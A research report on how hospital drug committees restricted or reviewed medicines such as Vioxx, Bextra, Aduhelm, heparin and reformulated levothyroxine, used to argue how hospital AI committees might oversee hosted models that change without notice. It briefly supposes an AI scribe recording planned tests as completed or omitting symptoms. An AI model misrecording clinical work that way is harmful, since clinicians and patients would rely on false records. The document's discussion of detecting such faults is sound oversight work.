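The card set criteria restricting the use of Vioxx, but Kaiser left the final decision to the doctor. In a short commentary, *Use Evidence Save Lives*, Brownlee reports that Kaiser's patients received Vioxx at a tenth of the rate of other patients in northern California in 2003.

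The card describes COX-2 inhibitors as no better than older drugs for pain and no guarantee against bleeding. It warns of effects on the kidneys, blood pressure and heart failure similar to those of the older drugs, but does not mention heart attacks. Wagner's later slides do cite the heart attacks in VIGOR, so Kaiser evidently took them into account at some point. But the original restriction rested largely on the drugs' lack of extra benefit for most patients, and it also protected those patients from the heart attack risk.

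Parkland, a public health system in Dallas, went further. About a year before the withdrawal, a subcommittee of its drug committee reviewed the evidence on COX-2 inhibitors and found them neither more effective nor safer than the older drugs, and the committee took the whole class off the formulary. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Formulary Decision-makers update P&T policies following COX-2 inhibitors* (2005) quotes a Parkland vice president who explained the decision by saying that the drugs cost more per day without any demonstrable benefit.

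Neither organisation found a new harm. They read published evidence more sceptically than most, and they asked what the drug added before asking whether it was dangerous. An AI committee can take the same approach. If a hospital allows a general-purpose model only where it has shown a real benefit, fewer patients will be exposed when an update goes wrong, even if the committee never notices the update.

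But these successes were chosen after the fact. Priority Health, a Michigan health plan, tightened its rules on the remaining COX-2 inhibitor only after Vioxx had left the market, although it had access to the same literature. Wagner also credits Kaiser with avoiding 400 sudden deaths in Southern California, but Wagner's slides include no calculation, so the figure is better read as Kaiser's claim than as a finding.

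### What Kaiser's own data added

Kaiser later looked for the harm in its own records, in a study led by David Graham of the FDA. Spence describes the method in *Using Large Databases to Inform Decision Making*. The researchers started with 1.4 million Californians who had taken an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001, and found 8,199 who had had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched each one to four others of the same age and sex in the same region, and compared which painkillers the two groups were taking. If Vioxx were harmless, its users should have been about equally common in both groups after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

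The team compared current users with people who had stopped taking such painkillers at least two months earlier. In the first version of the results, which Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch* summarises, high-dose Vioxx multiplied the risk by 3.15 and the standard dose by 1.29. The team then corrected how it had applied its entry criteria, which removed 56 cases and 1,300 of the people matched to cases. The final paper, from January 2005, gives 3.00 and 1.23. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* gives a revised figure of 1.34 for all doses combined.

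The correction barely mattered, and the small numbers were a bigger problem. The high-dose result depends on ten people with heart disease and eight without, and the plausible range for the true figure runs from 1.09 to 8.31. For the standard dose, the range includes the possibility of no effect. Kaiser had restricted Vioxx so successfully that the drug was harder to study, because fewer than 27,000 of the 1.4 million people had taken it, compared with almost a million for ibuprofen. The team got a clearer answer by comparing Vioxx with Celebrex, another COX-2 inhibitor. The risk was 59% higher with Vioxx, and the range ruled out equal risk.

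The Kaiser study mostly confirmed a danger that VIGOR had revealed four years earlier, but it also weakened a defense of Vioxx. VIGOR had no placebo group, so a defender could argue that naproxen had protected people's hearts, rather than that Vioxx had harmed them. Kaiser's data showed no such protection and suggested a 14% higher risk with naproxen. Graham presented the findings in August 2004. Merck withdrew Vioxx the following month, after another trial found the same kind of harm. Levine testified that the Kaiser study contributed to the withdrawal, while Spence's timeline attributes it to the trial.

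Researchers did this work with linked pharmacy, laboratory, hospital and death records for some six million people, which no committee at a single hospital could have done. The method also required the drug to stay the same. A Vioxx tablet from 1999 was the same product as one from 2001, so the team could pool three years of data. If Merck had changed the formula every few months without announcing it, the study would have averaged the effects of several different drugs and might have missed a bad version among good ones.

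Kaiser also checked the effects of a drug switch it made in 2002, when it moved more than 35,000 Californian members to the cholesterol drug lovastatin. Some of its clinicians worried about muscle damage, so researchers examined a year of blood tests for a marker of it. Levine reports that lovastatin carried no higher risk of serious elevations in the marker than moderate to high doses of simvastatin, a similar drug. Kaiser could run that check because it knew which patients had switched and had their blood tests on file. When an AI model is updated without notice, a hospital doesn't know which patients' care involved the new version.

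### Bextra

In January 2005, four months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Kaiser ordered its California pharmacies to stop dispensing Pfizer's COX-2 inhibitor Bextra (valdecoxib). A spokeswoman said it was Kaiser's first ban on an FDA-approved prescription drug. The ban was to start on 1 February for new prescriptions and 1 March for refills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser Orders Ban on Arthritis Drug Bextra*. Kaiser said it would contact prescribers with alternatives.

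Kaiser again acted on harm that others had found. Pfizer had said the year before that Bextra increased heart attacks and strokes in people who had undergone coronary bypass surgery. According to California Healthline's *Kaiser Permanente Bans Use of Bextra Over Safety Concerns*, Levine explained that Bextra had no unique benefit to outweigh its possible risks. The FDA reached a similar view about two months after Kaiser, in April 2005, when it asked Pfizer to suspend sales, citing risks to the heart and skin and no advantage over other drugs.

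The ban probably changed little in practice, because Kaiser's doctors were already avoiding Bextra. The drug was also easy to give up. Levine said ibuprofen and diclofenac were equally effective painkillers, but Kaiser's own study had just estimated that heart risk was about 60% higher with diclofenac than in people who had stopped taking such drugs. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, but it shows why a committee that removes one product also needs to check the ones patients will take instead. The same would apply to a hospital that replaced a faulty AI scribe with a competitor's.

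### Aduhelm

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm (aducanumab), Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Duke Health's *What You Need to Know About Aducanumab* (2021) explains why the decision was controversial. Aduhelm removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but the trials had not proved that it helped their thinking. Biogen had stopped both trials early for lack of benefit, then reviewed the data and found a small improvement in one subgroup. All but one member of the FDA's expert panel had voted against approval.

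Several large health systems declined to offer Aduhelm. Cleveland Clinic announced on 15 July that it would not administer the drug, citing the data on safety and efficacy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai say they won’t administer Aduhelm*. Its doctors could still prescribe Aduhelm, but patients had to go elsewhere for the infusions. Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals, also declined to offer the drug after its drug committee reviewed it. Endpoints News' *Major Massachusetts hospitals decide against using Biogen's Aduhelm* reports that a former member of the FDA's advisory panel helped with that decision. Duke's committee also declined it in October.

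The Veterans Health Administration also kept Aduhelm off its national formulary, because it saw no robust benefit and a known safety problem. It allowed exceptions for individual patients. These patients needed a scan showing amyloid and tests to rule out a gene linked to brain swelling, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Several Health Systems Refuse to Cover Controversial New Alzheimer's Drug*.

None of these organisations discovered anything new about Aduhelm. They weighed public evidence and disagreed with the regulator, as its own advisers had done. Mass General Brigham's review also covered economic and operational matters, and Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year. Mount Sinai, in New York, said it would wait for a federal investigation into the approval. Biogen took Aduhelm off the market in 2024, but that does not settle who was right, because the company cited financial concerns,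 according to a later update to *Some Hospitals Refuse to Offer Alzheimer’s Drug Aduhelm* (Chan, 2021).

Cleveland Clinic finished its review more than five weeks after the approval, and Duke took almost five months. BioPharma Dive reported that Mass General Brigham expected its review to take three to four months. For a new drug, that delay is cautious, because patients do not receive the drug during the review. When a hosted model is updated, however, the new version is in use from the first day, so a longer review means longer exposure to a version the committee has not yet judged. In 2026, OpenAI re-pointed its alias chat-latest so often that a review as long as Mass General Brigham's could have ended with a verdict on a model that was no longer running.

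### Antibiotics

Trials of limits on antibiotics offer better evidence than the Vioxx and Aduhelm cases, which have no comparison showing what would have happened without a restriction. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, Peter Davey of the University of Dundee and colleagues analysed 221 studies of attempts to improve antibiotic prescribing in hospitals. According to the Pharmaceutical Journal, they separated restriction, such as formulary limits and automatic stop orders, from enablement, meaning advice and feedback to prescribers. Each helped doctors follow prescribing guidelines, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement.

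*Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections*, a later review, reports that in 14 randomised trials the programmes shortened antibiotic treatment from about 11 days to 9. About 11% of patients died with or without a programme, so shorter treatment did not appear to increase deaths. Hospital stays were probably about a day shorter, though the evidence for that was weaker.

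The Cochrane team warned that restriction could delay treatment that patients needed and damage trust and communication between the infection specialists and the doctors whose prescriptions they controlled. Its advantage over persuasion may also fade. The 2013 edition of the same review found that restriction did better after a month but made little or no difference later, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *What is the effectiveness of interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices* (2016).

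The figures for treatment length and deaths combine many kinds of programme, so they do not isolate the effect of restriction, let alone of a committee's vote. They do suggest that a hospital can restrict a widely used product without obvious harm, and that when it does, it should explain why and give doctors feedback.

### Expertise, authority and cost

Committees vary in how well they can do this work. Members of drug committees in Chilean public hospitals told researchers that they found the evidence hard to apply to local conditions and felt unable to challenge specialists from other fields. *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals* concludes that the committees also lacked the authority to influence prescribing, so the use of new drugs was left to individual doctors. The study was small and exploratory, and relied partly on the members' own accounts. But an AI committee could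 easily have similar problems, since clinicians who hesitate to question a cardiologist about a heart drug may be even less willing to question a vendor's engineers about routing and sampling.

Even a committee with authority cannot control every decision. According to Spence, a Kaiser study found that patients who had seen advertisements for COX-2 inhibitors and asked their doctors about them were four times as likely to receive one against Kaiser's guideline.

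Cost is a long-standing complaint, and some critics believe that formularies have shifted from choosing the best drugs towards saving money. Ciccarello and colleagues advise committees not to decide on economic grounds alone, and to consider costs beyond the purchase price. A drug that is cheap to buy may cost the hospital more overall if it requires extra monitoring or keeps patients in bed longer.

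Concern about cost can still benefit patients. At Parkland, high prices drew attention to drugs that turned out to be dangerous. A cheap drug with the same risk might have escaped notice. If AI committees review mainly large purchases, they could overlook a summarising feature that a vendor adds to existing software at no extra charge.

It is hard to establish whether drug committees make patients healthier. Much of the research describes how committees work. For example, Matlala, Gous and colleagues (2020), in *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*, observed 26 committee meetings in South African public hospitals. Observing meetings can show what members discuss, but not what happens to patients afterwards. *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?* recounts a 1982 study suggesting that having a formulary helped Ohio hospitals avoid ineffective drugs. The study could not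 detect any effect of how a committee worked on its results.

Kaiser's experience with isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, shows that good process figures don't guarantee better outcomes. Kaiser's pharmacies released the drug to women only after a negative pregnancy test. The programme documented a test for 98.5% of patients, and nobody with a positive result received the drug. Those results are excellent by the usual standards of a medication-use evaluation, but Wagner reports that the pregnancy rate among women taking the drug did not fall, because some patients did not follow the other precautions.

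## What happened when an approved drug changed after hospitals had adopted it?

A drug can change after a hospital has approved it. The manufacturer may buy an ingredient from a new supplier, move production to another factory or replace the filler in a tablet, while the name on the box stays the same. Patients usually notice nothing, but in the three cases below they fell ill or said they had. Heparin in the United States was contaminated, and manufacturers introduced new versions of two tablets containing the same thyroid hormone, Eltroxin in New Zealand and Levothyrox in France. Among drugs, these cases are the closest parallels to an AI model changing without notice, although only the change to heparin was secret.

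### Heparin, 2007 to 2008

Dialysis units use heparin in most sessions to stop blood from clotting in the machine that cleans it. On 4 January 2008, two children on dialysis at St. Louis Children's Hospital in Missouri had sudden allergic reactions. Their eyes, lips and tongues swelled, and their blood pressure fell dangerously low. Washington University in St. Louis' *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* recounts how the head of the unit, Anne Beck, contacted Alexis Elward, a specialist in children's infectious diseases. The hospital's records showed two similar incidents the previous November.

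Elward suspected a chemical cause, because the reactions seemed to start as soon as a child's blood reached the tubing. Elward and Marilyn Jones, a nurse who ran infection prevention for the hospital group, set up a command centre and checked drug lot numbers, tubing and water supplies. Published reports suggested heparin as a possible cause but described different symptoms. The children could not go without dialysis for long, so the staff changed the equipment, the water source and the drugs, switched to another company's heparin, and moved the clinic to a different part of the hospital, all at once. This was a good way to protect the children, but it made the cause hard to find because any one of the changes could have helped.

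The team also contacted Baxter, which made the heparin, and reported the reactions to the FDA, the state health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC learned of the reactions on 7 January and asked kidney specialists around the country about similar cases. Two days later a dialysis supply company told the agency about roughly 50 reactions in six states during the previous two weeks, many more than the hospital knew of. A second supplier had known of reactions as early as 10 December, according to the CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008).

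Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January. Four days later, another patient reacted to heparin from one of the recalled lots, which a dialysis unit was still using. Baxter and the FDA hesitated to recall the rest. The FDA estimated that the company supplied up to half of the country's heparin, and a shortage could have hurt more patients than the reactions did. Baxter recalled its remaining lots on 28 February, after the FDA concluded that other suppliers could meet demand.

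Elward's team knew that a study of its own would be "statistically underpowered" to find the cause. The CDC counted only eight reactions in four children at the hospital, and a hospital that gives every dialysis patient the same brand of heparin has no comparison group. The national investigation, reported in Blossom and colleagues' *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (2008), compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 used Baxter's heparin, and only one of the 23 did.

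In April, an international team identified the contaminant in the heparin as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate and showed how it could cause the reactions, according to MIT News. The contaminant is a chemically altered cartilage product that costs less than heparin and resembles it closely enough to pass the routine tests of the time. It triggers the release of bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes experiments in rats and pigs in which the contaminant sharply lowered blood pressure and a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the drop.

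Heparin comes from pig intestines, which small plants in China process before the material reaches a company like Baxter. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* concludes that someone intentionally added the contaminants in the first steps of production. Nobody had identified the culprits when Pew Charitable Trusts published *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* in 2012.

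Hospitals did not routinely record which lot of heparin a patient received, so investigators had trouble linking patients to lots. Blossom and colleagues could identify the lot for only 54 of the 152 reactions they studied, and 52 of those 54 followed contaminated heparin. For most of the rest, they knew only that the facility had contaminated heparin on the premises.

Dialysis staff and infection-control specialists, rather than a drug committee, reported the problem with heparin. A committee would have been unlikely to detect it, because heparin was an old drug that hospitals had long since accepted, and a medication-use evaluation would have shown the right patients getting the right dose. The clinicians also had an unusually clear signal. Heparin rarely causes allergic reactions, and among dialysis patients these began an average of five minutes after exposure, according to NEJM Clinician.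 Clinicians would have no such signal if an AI scribe started recording planned tests as completed.

### The harm that was harder to see

None of the 113 patients in the national study died. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* attributes 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions to contaminated heparin in 2008. The two accounts need not conflict, because the national study covered only allergic-type reactions in 13 states through the end of January.

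The second account comes from researchers in Brazil, whose hospital also used contaminated heparin. None of its patients reacted, apparently because the contaminant there had lost the chemical property that lowers blood pressure. The researchers knew about the contamination because they had tested the heparin. Watching only their patients would have given them no reason to think the product had changed.

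The contamination may also have caused harm that nobody recognised as an allergic reaction. Surgeons give large doses of heparin during heart operations. *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) examined records from Barnes-Jewish Hospital, also in St. Louis. The hospital had not recorded which lot each patient received either, so the researchers counted everyone who had heart surgery there between November 2007 and February 2008 as potentially exposed. They matched those 220 patients with 918 similar ones from the same months of other years.

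Serious complications, such as strokes, heart attacks and pneumonia, affected 20.9% of the exposed group and 12.0% of the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, about 26 exposed patients would have had complications, but 46 did. Deaths were also higher, at 5.9% against 3.5%, but chance could explain that difference. The evidence is suggestive at best, because pneumonia accounted for most of the gap in complications and a bad winter for chest infections could have produced the same pattern. If contaminated heparin was responsible, it caused about 20 extra complications at one hospital, and the finding appeared more than six years after the recall. The children's hospital had recognised swollen tongues as abnormal within days, but pneumonia is common enough after heart surgery that a few more cases would not stand out.

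### Eltroxin, 2007 to 2008

Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. Doctors use blood tests to adjust each patient's dose, because small differences in dose can matter. About 70,000 New Zealanders took GlaxoSmithKline's Eltroxin, which was the only brand of levothyroxine tablets approved in the country.

GlaxoSmithKline changed the tablets openly. It applied to Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, in March 2004 and received approval in November 2006. It wrote to health professionals twice in June 2007, around the time it began distributing the new tablets. The hormone still came from the same Austrian factory, but the tablets had different inactive ingredients and were a different size and colour. According to Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change*, pharmacies used up their old stock slowly, so some patients may not have received the new version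 until early 2008.

New Zealand's monitoring centre for side effects had received 14 reports about levothyroxine in about 30 years. The first report about the new tablets arrived on 8 October 2007. The news media began covering patients' complaints in mid-June 2008, and by 4 August the centre had 462 reports, 419 of them from after the coverage began. These figures come from bpac, which advises New Zealand's prescribers. Members of the public submitted more than 40% of the reports, which bpac calls unusual unless the media have highlighted an issue. Auckland, where the media paid less attention to the story, had 31% of the country's population but produced only 16% of the reports.

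Media coverage can't explain all the reports, because 43 arrived in the eight months before it began, about three times as many as in the previous three decades. Some patients also improved when they stopped taking the new tablets and got worse when they started again. This is better evidence of a real effect than the number of reports, although patients could see which tablet they were taking, and their expectations may have influenced how they felt.

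Medsafe had every batch that GlaxoSmithKline had supplied to New Zealand retested, both by the company and by an independent laboratory. The tablets contained the correct ingredients and the right amount of hormone. In October 2008 the government approved two alternative brands, and the monthly number of reports fell from 492 in September to 21 in November. A review by the British regulator, summarised in Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review*, found that Medsafe had acted appropriately. The reviewers assessed Medsafe's conduct, not whether the tablets had made particular patients ill.

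Even sound tablets could have caused a real change for some patients. Before approval, GlaxoSmithKline had given 36 healthy volunteers a single large dose of each of two versions, more than five weeks apart, and measured the hormone in their blood. Regulators treat two products as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average exposures falls between 80% and 125%.

For total exposure to the hormone, the interval was 90% to 95%, well within the limits. For the peak level, after subtracting the volunteers' own hormone, it was 77% to 89%, slightly outside them. Medsafe accepted this because the peak matters little for a drug with a half-life of more than five days. The older version in the trial was one that GlaxoSmithKline sold in Europe and had once sold in New Zealand, but apparently not the one being replaced there.

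According to bpac, up to 5% of patients might notice a stronger or weaker effect even when a new version passes this test. In New Zealand, 5% would be 3,500 people, far more than ever reported a problem. But Medsafe uses the same 5% for the chance that a trial will pass two products that are not equivalent. A comparison of averages does not show how many individuals respond differently, so bpac's figure is best treated as a rough guess.

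### Levothyrox, 2017 to 2018

In France, the authorities themselves asked for a version of Levothyrox that would keep its strength better in storage. Merck Serono, part of the German company Merck KGaA, replaced the lactose in the tablets with mannitol and citric acid. (Merck KGaA is separate from the American Merck that sold Vioxx.) The new version went on sale in March 2017 and replaced the old one, and about 2.2 million patients switched within months.

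The French medicines regulator, ANSM, expected some problems and opened a safety investigation in the month of the launch to watch for disturbed hormone levels and dosing mistakes. By mid-April 2018, 31,411 patients had reported side effects, or 1.43% of those taking the new version, which was more than ANSM had expected. Of these patients, 1,745 had hormone tests available from before and after the switch. Two-thirds of them still had normal results, 23% had too little thyroid hormone, and 10% had too much.

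Merck had tested the new version more thoroughly than GlaxoSmithKline had tested Eltroxin. Its trial had 204 healthy volunteers and used a tighter range, 90% to 111%, because small differences in dose matter so much with this drug. Average exposure from the new tablets was within 1% of that from the old. Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, argued that patients needed to know whether each of them could switch safely, which the average does not show.

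Suppose half the volunteers absorbed 25% more hormone from the new tablets and the other half absorbed 20% less. The two effects cancel in the kind of average that regulators use, because 1.25 times 0.8 is 1. With 204 volunteers, the confidence interval would run from about 97% to 103%, and the new tablets would pass easily even though every volunteer's effective dose had changed.

ANSM had published the trial's raw data, so Concordet and colleagues could calculate the ratio for each person. After they subtracted the body's own hormone, as European guidelines require, only 67 of the 204 volunteers (32.8%) had a ratio between 90% and 111%. Forty were below 80%, and 39 were above 125%. Without the subtraction, 170 were inside the range. Concordet and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' healthy thyroids made less hormone when the tablets supplied more, which hid part of the difference. A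 patient without a working thyroid cannot compensate like this.

The paper drew several objections. Nicolas (2019) challenged its method in *Comment on*, a letter to the same journal. According to the reply by Concordet (2019), Nicolas objected to judging individuals by a range validated only for averages. In another reply, Concordet (2019) quotes Merck's own researchers as writing that it was unclear how to interpret the share of people outside the range.

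The objections are reasonable, because each volunteer took each version only once. A person can absorb different amounts of a drug from identical tablets on different days. If this variation had a standard deviation of about 18%, volunteers who took the old tablets twice would also have ended up outside the range about two-thirds of the time. Merck would have had to give people the same version more than once to distinguish a real difference between the tablets from ordinary variation.

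Concordet and colleagues accept that the trial was not designed for their analysis and does not prove the two versions unsafe to swap, but they call the result a warning signal. They argue that large day-to-day variation would itself be worrying in a drug that needs such careful dosing. They also say, in *Authors' Reply to Coste et al* (2019), that they never set out to explain the patients' symptoms.

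Nobody else has explained them convincingly either. ANSM's *Enquête officielle sur les spécialités à base de Lévothyroxine* (2020) says earlier investigations confirmed that the switch could disturb hormone levels, but found no explanation for the number of reports and no group of patients at particular risk. Among 75 patients with serious side effects who changed to another levothyroxine product, 52% recovered or improved, compared with 38% of the 37 who stayed on the new Levothyrox, some of them at a different dose. The follow-up was often too short to judge, and patients were not randomly assigned to the two options.

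By 2019 the reports had nearly stopped. The monthly rate of the most serious cases reported to the regional monitoring centres fell by 90% between the first three investigations and the fourth, although the number of people taking the drug had barely changed. The rate may have fallen because patients who tolerated the new version badly had switched to other brands, because doctors had adjusted doses, or because the public had lost interest.

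Laboratory work has not settled the matter. AlBathish, Gazy and Al Jamal (2025), in *A Comparative pH‐Dissolution Profile Analysis of Selected Commercial Levothyroxine Formulations in Lebanon*, found significant differences in dissolution among four levothyroxine products, including the old and new versions of Euthyrox, Merck's name for the drug outside France. However, dissolution in a flask is only indirect evidence of how much hormone reaches a patient.

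### What American law requires when a drug changes

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer must notify the FDA of every change, however small, to the conditions in the drug's approval, beyond the variations that the approval already allows. It must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before it distributes the changed product. The FDA (2004) adopted these rules to carry out a 1997 law. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

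| Potential for harm | What the manufacturer must do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial | Get the FDA's approval before distributing the changed drug | A new formulation, including new inactive ingredients; a change in chemical synthesis that may affect impurities |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution, which the FDA can block during that time | Loosening a test limit to match an official standard |
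| Moderate, in categories that the FDA selects | Notify the FDA, and begin distribution once the agency has received the notice | Adding a quality test; strengthening a warning on the label |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report, with its date and the test results | New equipment of the same design; removing an ingredient that only adds colour |

Under these rules, the new inactive ingredients in Eltroxin and Levothyrox would normally have needed approval before the change. A manufacturer can also agree with the FDA on tests and pass marks before it makes a certain type of change. Changes that follow the agreed plan may qualify for a lighter procedure.

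Drugs and hosted models differ most when a change looks harmless, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did to OpenAI. A drug manufacturer that expected a change to have little effect would still have to assess it, record the date and send the evidence to the FDA, if only in an annual report.

Manufacturers owe these duties to the FDA, however, and nothing in the section requires them to tell a hospital's drug committee that they have replaced a machine or altered a production step. The FDA itself may learn of minor changes only months later. For hospitals, many manufacturing changes are therefore silent updates. Hospitals can tolerate this because the FDA receives the evidence and, if it rejects a change, can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the changed drug. Relying on the regulator also lets hospitals accept generic drugs without a full review.

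The rules also depend on honest reporting. They could not have stopped the heparin contamination, because whoever added the cheaper substance did not intend to tell anyone, and the standard tests could not detect it.

### What made tracing possible

In the spring of 2008, chemists could still examine the contaminated heparin that Baxter had put into vials the previous autumn, because the drug in those vials had not changed. A hosted AI model can change, and although a hospital can keep the notes its AI scribe wrote in January, it cannot keep the system that wrote them. Even pinning the model to a specific snapshot fixes only the weights, and only until the developer retires that snapshot.

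American law also requires drug packages to carry a lot number that can be used to determine their complete manufacturing history, according to the eCFR. Hosted models have no public equivalent that covers the whole served system, though OpenAI's backend code, now deprecated, came closest.

A version number would help only if hospitals stored it. In 2008 every vial had a lot number printed on it, but investigators could link a patient to a lot in only about a third of the reactions. An AI scribe's version number is easier to record, because software can attach it to every note automatically, whereas a nurse has to copy the lot number from a vial.

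Hosted models can be compared with other products or earlier versions, within limits. St. Louis Children's Hospital could switch to another company's heparin, and the CDC could compare dialysis units that used different brands. Hospitals also use different AI scribes, and a vendor can run the same recorded consultation through an old snapshot and a new one. This is much easier than testing two versions of a drug on the same patient, but it is possible only while the old snapshot is available. When a developer re-points an alias to a new snapshot, every hospital whose product relies on that alias may move at about the same time, leaving no group on the old version. French patients had a similar problem until October 2017, when imports of Euthyrox restored access to the old Levothyrox formula.

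Pooled reports also helped the CDC link, within two days, the illnesses of a handful of children in St. Louis to those of about 50 adults in six states. A hospital that found a fault in its AI scribe would likewise need somewhere to report it, and someone able to combine that report with others.

The regulators could also test the product without relying on the manufacturer. FDA staff went to St. Louis to collect heparin samples, and Medsafe sent Eltroxin to an independent laboratory. A hospital that uses an AI scribe has only a connection to another company's computers, so an inspector investigating a fault could not collect a sample of the model there. The inspector could send test questions to the service as it ran that day, but would need the developer's help and good records to reconstruct the version that was running when the fault occurred.

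Even with identifiable tablets, a nationwide reporting system and its own laboratories, ANSM could not explain the Levothyrox reports. Tiredness was the most common complaint among the serious cases in its 2020 report, and people feel tired for many reasons. A scribe that began to omit a few more symptoms than before would present a similar problem, because scribes were already omitting some.

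## What do hospital AI committees check now?

*The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, 2020) proposed that health systems oversee AI tools much as antibiotic stewardship committees oversee antibiotics. A stewardship programme would make sure that a hospital used its AI tools safely, effectively and fairly, and that diverse groups of patients benefited.

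After an antibiotic is approved, the pharmacists and infection specialists on a hospital's antibiotic stewardship team watch how doctors prescribe it, advise them, and keep some drugs in reserve. They must also check whether each drug still works, since bacteria become resistant while the tablets stay the same. In this respect, antibiotics resemble hosted models more than most drugs on the formulary do. But a hospital laboratory can grow a patient's bacteria and test which antibiotics stop them, while an AI committee has no such routine test for an AI scribe.

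Surgeons have since proposed something closer to a formulary. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a June 2026 white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, recommends that each hospital have a chief health AI officer. This person would vet new models, monitor those in use and phase out those that underperform. The white paper also suggests tracking how clinicians use AI tools day to day, as clinical pharmacists do with drugs.

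*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, an August 2026 framework for heart-disease tools, proposes that the committee decide before launch what to monitor, how often to review the tool and how to handle material updates. The hospital would keep its own record of the version in use, and a new version would trigger a reassessment in proportion to the change. A hospital could not keep such a record for the scribes that Fox and colleagues examined, because they came without version information.

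### Michigan Medicine

The *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets out the rules for the AI committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Nine departments or units have a vote, including nursing informatics, radiology, pathology, ethics and IT. Pharmacists attend but don't vote. At least six of the nine must be present for a decision, and everyone voting has to agree. The committee meets monthly for 90 minutes.

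A review starts when someone wants IT resources for an AI tool or wants to put one into clinical or operational use. The co-chairs meet the requester and check whether the need is real, whether the hospital or one of its existing vendors already has something similar, and whether there is reliable data to test the tool with. The full committee then considers whether the tool has an executive sponsor, a technical owner and good documentation, and whether it introduces bias.

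The committee can also ask for a six-month trial in which the tool runs on current data outside the clinical workflow, so that staff can validate it. The committee then decides whether clinicians should start using the tool.

The charter gives the committee some leverage because the IT department looks to the committee for guidance before allocating staff and money. This leverage works best for tools that need installing, since a vendor can edit its system prompt without any help from the hospital's IT department.

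The charter sets no date for a second review after approval and does not mention vendor updates, so the committee would review an updated tool only if somebody brought it back. The members may do more than the charter requires, but a hospital that copied the charter would have a careful approval process without a procedure for reviewing tools that change afterward.

Running a sepsis score in the background for six months is a thorough trial, but a hosted model might change during that time. Chauvin and colleagues found that endpoints at three hosting companies changed an average of 0.8 to 2.2 times a year. If changes happen at random, the chance of at least one during a six-month trial is between about one in three and two in three. A vendor that updates its product every two weeks, as healow does, would release about 13 versions in that time, so the committee would be approving the latest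 version partly on the results of earlier ones.

Meeting more often would help only a little. Twelve 90-minute meetings a year give the committee 18 hours. If it reviewed all 26 releases of one such product in a year, it would have about 40 minutes for each and no time for anything else.

### Tampa, Duke and Wisconsin

The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved its AI committee's charter in July 2021. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022) describes the committee's seven subcommittees, including ones for ethics, education and 3D printing. One subcommittee assesses commercial products under six headings: relevance, usability, risks, regulation, technical requirements and finances. No heading is devoted to updates, though a reviewer could ask about them under risks or technical requirements. The ethics subcommittee works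 from World Health Organization principles, such as transparency and accountability.

In 2022 the Tampa committee was assessing a few commercial algorithms for pathology and radiology. A tool that looks for cancer on a slide has a narrow task, and a pathologist can check its answer. The committee's six headings suit that kind of product better than they suit an AI scribe that may gain functions after the hospital buys it.

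Duke's health system, in North Carolina, starts with an inventory. Anyone with an electronic algorithm that may affect patient care must register it, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers both machine learning and simple formulas that clinicians have agreed on among themselves. When a committee receives notice that a model is being retired, an inventory helps it identify which of its products use that model.

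Duke's programme, ABCDS Oversight, covered 52 algorithms in 2022. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes a main committee with three specialised subcommittees. The medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer co-chaired the main committee. A university lawyer and the director of the board that reviews research on human subjects lead the regulatory subcommittee, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*.

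Like Michigan, Duke tries out a model before launch, in a phase that *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* calls silent evaluation. Duke puts more emphasis on what happens after launch. Armando Bedoya, the physician who led the 2022 paper on the programme, said that its reviews continue for as long as a tool is in use. Duke Health's *Empowering Safe, Fair, and Effective AI in Healthcare* lists checkpoints from development or purchase to monitoring.

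*AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper, describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and lists Duke's method for detecting drift, a gradual change in data or performance, as "not specified". The AEGIS team was comparing Duke with its own automated system, so it had a reason to stress the gap. The team's system checks each iteration of a model against a minimum standard and a fixed performance reference. In a test on sepsis prediction, the seventh iteration did worse than the reference, and the system sent it for clinical review instead of approving or rejecting it.

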